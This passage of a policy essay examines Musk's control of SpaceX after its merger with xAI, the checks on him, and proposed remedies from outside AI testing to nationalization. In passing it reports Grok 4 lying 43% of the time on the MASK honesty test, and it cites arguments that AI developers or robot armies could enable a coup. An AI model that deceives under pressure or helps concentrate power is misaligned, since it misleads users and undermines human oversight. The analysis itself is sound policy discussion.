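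So when SpaceX's committee refused to pay more, it was protecting Musk's fortune along with the other shareholders'. He didn't get the merger he wanted, but this is weak evidence that SpaceX's directors would defy him if doing so cost him money. Tesla's committee provides better evidence, because it apparently held out for a price he had reason to resist.

Berkowitz cautioned that the announcement could be part of a continuing negotiation, since Musk leads both companies. Tesla's shares fell by more than 11% that morning while SpaceX's fell by about 2%, so SpaceX could now offer a premium over Tesla's new price and still pay less than it would have before the fall. If a deal goes through, Tesla's work on robots would move into a combined group run by Musk, possibly with SpaceX's voting structure. That is relevant to Forethought's argument that robots able to replace soldiers are one route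 to seizing power.

### Founders, rivals and governments

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* that critics of supervoting shares have misread the classic text they rely on, a 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. Berle and Means worried about companies with so many small shareholders that hired managers, who owned no stock, answered to nobody. Sonnenfeld and Tian see a controlling shareholder as a solution to that problem. They cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, who used their voting power to fund bets that took a decade to pay off, but grant that other controllers have used such power to entrench failure. SpaceX's history fits the favorable examples, since it worked on reusable rockets and Starlink for years before they became a large business.

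But Musk's control of SpaceX is more extreme than those precedents. Buffett had roughly 30% of Berkshire's votes, and Alphabet's two founders have needed each other to form a majority. Musk alone has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX. His large stake answers the usual complaint that controllers take big risks with other people's money, but that answer would be much weaker if he sold most of his stock.

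The defense of founder control is also mainly about returns to shareholders, who chose to invest on these terms. In *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, Sulaeman (2026) describes supporters as arguing that power grids and permits are too slow, AI is too important to wait, and investors who want a share of the future must accept unusual control. Sulaeman objects that the costs of SpaceX's data centers also fall on communities and the environment. The same objection applies to political power, since Ukrainian soldiers never agreed to these terms and people who read Grok's answers on X mostly didn't either.

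Another reply is that rivals and governments can restrain Musk from outside, even if nobody inside SpaceX can. OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from Cursor ended with stronger contractual protections against SpaceX. The US government is a major customer, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as xAI, so it doesn't have to depend on Grok. Public pressure probably helped in Ukraine too. When Starlink service returned, Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*).

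The government is less able to restrain Musk where it depends on SpaceX. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's federal contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA uses to send astronauts to the International Space Station, but he dropped the threat within hours. Both men had something to lose, which probably helped end the quarrel. But if a president and Musk agree, the government adds to Musk's power instead of checking it. Forethought lists heads of state and the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

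Defenders can also point out that the argument applies to every leading AI developer, and most of all to whichever has the best models. Musk has made a version of this point for more than a decade. He helped found OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, and xAI can claim the same role against OpenAI. Forethought gives this claim some support, since it considers a coup significantly more likely if a single developer is far ahead. But it also sees a serious risk when several companies are about equally capable, because the danger also comes from how few people control each one.

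Another competitor does nothing about that second problem, and SpaceX has fewer internal checks than some of its rivals. OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss Altman, and at Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no stock in the company can elect a majority of the board. Neither arrangement is proven, and Altman's return within days shows that a formal power of dismissal can have little effect. Meta is the closest parallel to SpaceX. Other shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who also controls both an AI developer and social networks with an enormous audience, but he doesn't run a satellite system that an army needs in order to fight.

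## Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Proposed remedies range from letting outsiders test Grok to nationalizing SpaceX. Most of their supporters were thinking of rockets and satellites, so the proposals often cover the AI business only because SpaceX now owns it.

### Letting outsiders test the models

Outside testing addresses one worry about Musk's control, that a developer could hide what its models can do or whom they obey. Two of SpaceXSI's competitors have recently accepted more outside testing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.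 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

SpaceXSI doesn't appear to have announced anything comparable. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, then published one in August along with a risk framework. One of the framework's criteria was a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. xAI measured Grok 4's rate at 43%. An outside evaluator could have asked why 50% was an acceptable limit.

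The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent evaluators but allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified one.

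American state law is weaker. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount SpaceX's AI segment took in about every 17 minutes in the third quarter. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

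Without any new law, Musk could give evaluators the same access that Anthropic gives them, but he could also withdraw it. Evaluators can publish a finding but can't stop him from acting. In July 2025, Musk said publicly that he was changing Grok's answers, so secrecy was not the main problem. Testing also wouldn't help a rival that needs one of Musk's rockets.

### Changing the charter

Pension funds objected to SpaceX's charter before the listing. Such investors often want a majority of independent directors and a sunset clause, which turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange to require sunset clauses of no more than seven years. A seven-year limit would end SpaceX's supervoting shares by June 2033.

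A sunset clause that reduced every share to one vote would still leave Musk with much of his control, because his current holding would give him 44.7% of the votes. Even if every other voter opposed him, he would win unless holders of at least about 81% of the other shares voted. He would no longer be guaranteed control of the board, but removing him would take unusually well-organized opposition from other shareholders.

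SpaceX can't add a sunset clause for supervoting shares to its charter without Musk's votes. Nasdaq could require such a clause as a condition of listing, but it might lose companies to other exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on shareholder voting rights in 1988, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because it exceeded the agency's authority. A general ban on permanent supervoting shares would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

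Better shareholder rights also mainly protect shareholders. Independent directors might well have questioned the price SpaceX paid for xAI, but they would have had the same financial reason as Musk to favor Grok over its rivals. The Bulwark (2026), a political outlet founded by conservative critics of Trump, argued in its case for nationalization that the security risks "would still exist no matter who controlled the company". It also wrote that because no shareholder can outvote Musk, the US government is exposed to one owner's whim. A sunset clause would help with that exposure but not with the security risks.

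### Contract terms and second suppliers

As a customer, the government has more influence over SpaceX than most shareholders do. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, recommended adding conditions on competition and data access to space contracts and preserving alternative launch capacity. Agencies can usually add contract terms without a new law. An agency could forbid SpaceX to change a military service without written approval, or require notice before SpaceXSI altered a model the agency relied on.

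Government contracts could also help with the competition problem. The antitrust writer Matt Stoller alleges that SpaceX sometimes charges less than its costs to keep competitors out and reserves the right to match a rival's better offer (cited in Kuttner 2025, *Steve Bannon Is Right About Elon Musk*). The government could require SpaceX to give up any such practices as a condition of its contracts.

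SpaceX itself benefited from the search for a second supplier. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had almost all military launch work when SpaceX broke into the market, partly by suing the Air Force, as the reporter Eric Lipton recounted in Brookings' *How much influence do private firms have over space policy?*. In April 2025 the Space Force divided its most demanding launches among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, with SpaceX expected to get the largest share, according to Masoud (2026), in *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem*.

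The Space Force's announcement gives a rough idea of the cost of keeping alternatives to SpaceX. It expected to pay SpaceX $5.9 billion for 28 missions, United Launch Alliance $5.4 billion for 19 and Blue Origin $2.4 billion for seven, or about $210 million, $280 million and $340 million a mission. If SpaceX had flown all 54 at its own average price, the government would have saved a little over $2 billion, which is a modest price for insurance against losing access to orbit. That estimate is rough because the missions differ, and SpaceX might have charged more without competition.

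But alternatives to SpaceX take years to develop. When Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule in June 2025, officials quickly asked Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space when their rockets would be ready, Kuttner reported. NASA's immediate alternatives for carrying astronauts were Russia's Soyuz and Boeing's unreliable Starliner, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. An Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *SpaceX Congressional Scrutiny Looms in Congress* (2026) found that the government still had no replacement for SpaceX on critical missions and probably wouldn't for years.

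Procurement habits make the delay worse. Masoud cites Jacques Gansler, a former head of Pentagon procurement, who wrote in 2011 that managers avoid the small upfront cost of a second supplier while the existing supplier lobbies against one. The Pentagon has also often bought weapons without the technical data that anyone other than the supplier would need to maintain them.

The dispute over Ukraine is the best reason to doubt that contract terms are enough. The US government formally controls Starshield, but *Nationalize SpaceX* (Galloway, 2026) reports that a US official told The Economist that October's restrictions had bypassed the Pentagon. SpaceX restored part of the service only after the Pentagon pushed back. If that account is right, the government already had the formal authority that a better contract would give it. A technical safeguard that stopped SpaceX from changing the service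 on its own might have helped more.

### Common-carrier rules for launch

An essay in Slow Boring proposed common-carrier rules for SpaceX's launches. SpaceX could set its own prices, but it would have to publish them and offer them to everyone, with no special deals for Musk's other businesses. The essay compared this with telephone service, where a phone company that bought a computer maker couldn't give it better network access than the computer maker's competitors got.

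Slow Boring's proposal is modeled on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Railroads had been giving secret rebates to favored shippers, and the Act required them to publish their rates and charge the same for similar service. It also required rates to be "reasonable and just", which the proposal does not.

Requiring SpaceX to charge everyone the same published price would leave a loophole. Suppose a launch costs SpaceX 60 and the published price is 100. A rival AI developer pays 100. SpaceX's own AI business, which develops Grok, is also charged 100, but that money stays inside the company, so the group spends only 60. SpaceX could raise the price to 150 and hurt its rivals while still charging everyone the same. The loophole shrinks when SpaceX's rockets are fully booked, because each launch for Grok then displaces a paying customer.

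Congress faced much the same problem with railroads that owned coal mines. In 1906 it banned railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. An equivalent rule would stop SpaceX from launching its own AI satellites, which would eliminate the main saving that SpaceX claimed for the merger. A milder option is for a regulator to set or cap launch prices, but the regulator would need to know the costs of a rocket that SpaceX is still developing. A rule requiring SpaceX to treat competitors equally when it assigns launch dates would be easier to enforce, and it might matter more than price to a start-up racing its rivals.

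Any of these rules would need an act of Congress, since the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches for safety and doesn't regulate their prices. Slow Boring would consider removing the rules once the market had three or four viable competitors, but railroad regulation lasted for decades after competition arrived. Trucks were taking business from railroads by the 1930s, yet Congress responded in 1935 by regulating trucking too, and it didn't substantially free the railroads until the 1970s and 1980. The rules could also protect SpaceX from competition if regulators applied the same costly obligations to every small launch company. Covering only companies with a dominant share of launches would reduce that risk.

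### Undoing the merger

The deal that Slow Boring wanted to block has closed, but under the Clayton Act the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general can still ask a court to undo a merger that may substantially lessen competition. Neither federal agency is publicly known to have challenged this one.

Courts have reversed old vertical deals. The chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and the government didn't sue until 1949. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage in selling paints and fabrics to the carmaker. But the government failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and in November 2025 a judge rejected its attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. A case against SpaceX would also depend on a market for orbital computing that barely exists.

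The effect of a court-ordered separation would depend heavily on how it was done. The simplest method is a spin-off, which gives each SpaceX shareholder a matching stake in a new AI company. Musk would still control both companies, and the other shareholders would own the same fraction of each. If SpaceX turned away a launch customer to help the AI company, shareholders would still recover through their AI shares whatever they lost through their SpaceX shares. The interests of the two companies' shareholders would diverge only gradually, as the shares were traded.

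Selling the AI business to a different owner would address both objections to the combination by removing the incentive for foreclosure and ending Musk's control of Grok. But xAI was valued at $250 billion even before its revenue surged, and few buyers could pay that much. The most obvious buyers are competitors such as Google, whose purchase would raise a more conventional antitrust problem. The challenger defense is now a somewhat weaker reason to keep the companies together, because the AI segment brings in more revenue than Starlink and could raise money alone more easily than xAI could in February, though the segment still depends heavily on renting computers to the companies it is trying to catch.

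### A golden share or nationalization

Calls to nationalize SpaceX first attracted wide attention during Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, urged the president to seize the company under the Defense Production Act. Writers on the left supported the idea for different reasons. Jacobin's *We Should Immediately Nationalize SpaceX and Starlink* objected to one wealthy person controlling a space program that depends on public money.

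The idea of nationalization returned in October 2026 after the restrictions in Ukraine. Robert Reich, a former secretary of labor, urged Democrats on his podcast to "lay the groundwork for nationalizing Starlink and SpaceX" (Maloney, 2026, *Taking a Stand Against Musk*). Reich argued that infrastructure built with public money and essential to defense should serve the public. Meyerson blamed about 45 years of contracting out government work, and called for nationalization to return decisions about war to officials voters can remove.

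Musk replied that Reich was proposing "stealing companies" and called for him to go to prison. Other opponents made the property-rights objection in more detail. After Brock endorsed the idea on X (Brock 2026, *Too Big to Nationalize*), people told him that seizing assets in the national interest was communist and that Starlink was a commercial service with terms of use like any other. Brock answered that a company's relationship with society changes once it becomes critical infrastructure. His argument is more convincing for Starshield, which SpaceX built for governments, than for Grok, which has several close substitutes.

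The Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so nationalization needn't be theft. But at early December's share price, buying all of SpaceX would cost about $1.8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Bannon's proposal to use the Defense Production Act instead probably wouldn't work. The Act lets a president put government orders ahead of others, but the power it gave presidents to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

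In *Is It Time to Nationalize Starlink or Even SpaceX?*, Hartmann (2026) points out that the United States has nationalized companies repeatedly. However, the precedents mostly involve wars or failing businesses. In 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward out of his office after he refused to honor wartime labor agreements. Galloway notes that such wartime interventions had exit plans, whereas Meyerson proposes no date for returning SpaceX to private owners. SpaceX is also not a failing business, since it made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

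Opponents also argue that a government-owned SpaceX would stop innovating. A good example for them is the Space Launch System, the rocket that NASA owns and designed with its traditional contractors. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the rocket's first four Artemis flights would cost $4.1 billion. Even Kuttner, who favors nationalization, acknowledges that the government turned to SpaceX partly because it was cheaper. Public ownership might hurt Starlink's existing network less than it would hurt Starship or Grok, which SpaceX is still developing.

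The most serious objection is that nationalization would transfer Musk's power to a president. Meyerson accepts that Trump also governs by whim but replies that presidents face term limits and Musk doesn't. This answer is reasonable for satellites but weaker for AI and social media, because term limits depend on fair elections, and a president who controlled X and Grok could influence what voters read.

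Galloway offers a partial solution by describing nationalization as "a dimmer, not a switch", meaning that government control can vary in degree. At the low end, a state sets a private utility's rates and may require the utility to get permission before cutting off someone's heat in winter. The federal government has more control over U.S. Steel through the golden share it took when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. U.S. Steel now needs the president's approval to move its headquarters or cut capital spending. Since June 2025, the government has also made deals for stakes in 41 companies, including 9.9% of Intel.

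Galloway's range of remedies reflects how far the government intervenes, not how much discretion a president gets. The golden share requires almost no public ownership, yet it gives one politician control over specific company decisions. A utility-style rule that barred SpaceX from cutting off a military customer without a published reason would give the president much less personal power, especially if courts enforced it. Galloway himself calls observers "rightly alarmed" that presidents are gaining a say over who runs companies, and mentions Jensen Huang, whose return as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 Trump took credit for.

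An independent public corporation could also limit the White House's influence over SpaceX. Congress could give the corporation's directors long, staggered terms and restrict the grounds for dismissing them. Restrictions on dismissal have become less dependable, however, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their legal challenges continued.

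A golden share in SpaceX would be easier to obtain than the whole company, but the government would still need Musk's agreement or a new law. It had leverage over Nippon Steel because the foreign purchase of U.S. Steel needed its approval. It would have to press SpaceX through contracts or licenses, and its dependence on the company limits how much pressure it could apply. A veto over service cuts might have helped Ukraine if Musk acted alone, but it would have made no difference if he and the White House agreed.

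The better version of nationalization would probably cover launch and satellites but leave Grok and X privately owned. Meyerson's reasons apply only to that part of SpaceX. Galloway mentions AI among the technologies that modern armies need, but his case against Musk is mainly about Starlink. Separating the businesses would also end SpaceX's incentive to hold back Grok's competitors. But Musk would keep his AI developer and social network, so anyone who mainly fears one person controlling AI would still need another remedy.

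### What Congress could do in 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Raw Story's *Trump's 'original sin' in crosshairs of looming Congressional investigation list* (2026) reports that, before the election, several House committees were planning to investigate Musk, including his role in restricting Ukraine's satellite service. Sources told Novelly (2026), in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress*, that the military's reliance on SpaceX may also become a subject of inquiry. *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right* (Keith, 2026) reports that some Republican lawmakers also see SpaceX's growing power as a security concern.

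Common-carrier rules, a national requirement for outside AI testing and nationalization would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The Bennett School doubts that any administration has a strong incentive to curb SpaceX, because doing so would slow the United States in its competition with China. Money for second launch suppliers is more plausible, since it fits within ordinary defense spending and doesn't require anyone to take a position on Musk. Investigations are the easiest to begin, because a committee can subpoena the Starshield contract and the October orders without the president's consent, although the White House could fight the release of its own records in court.
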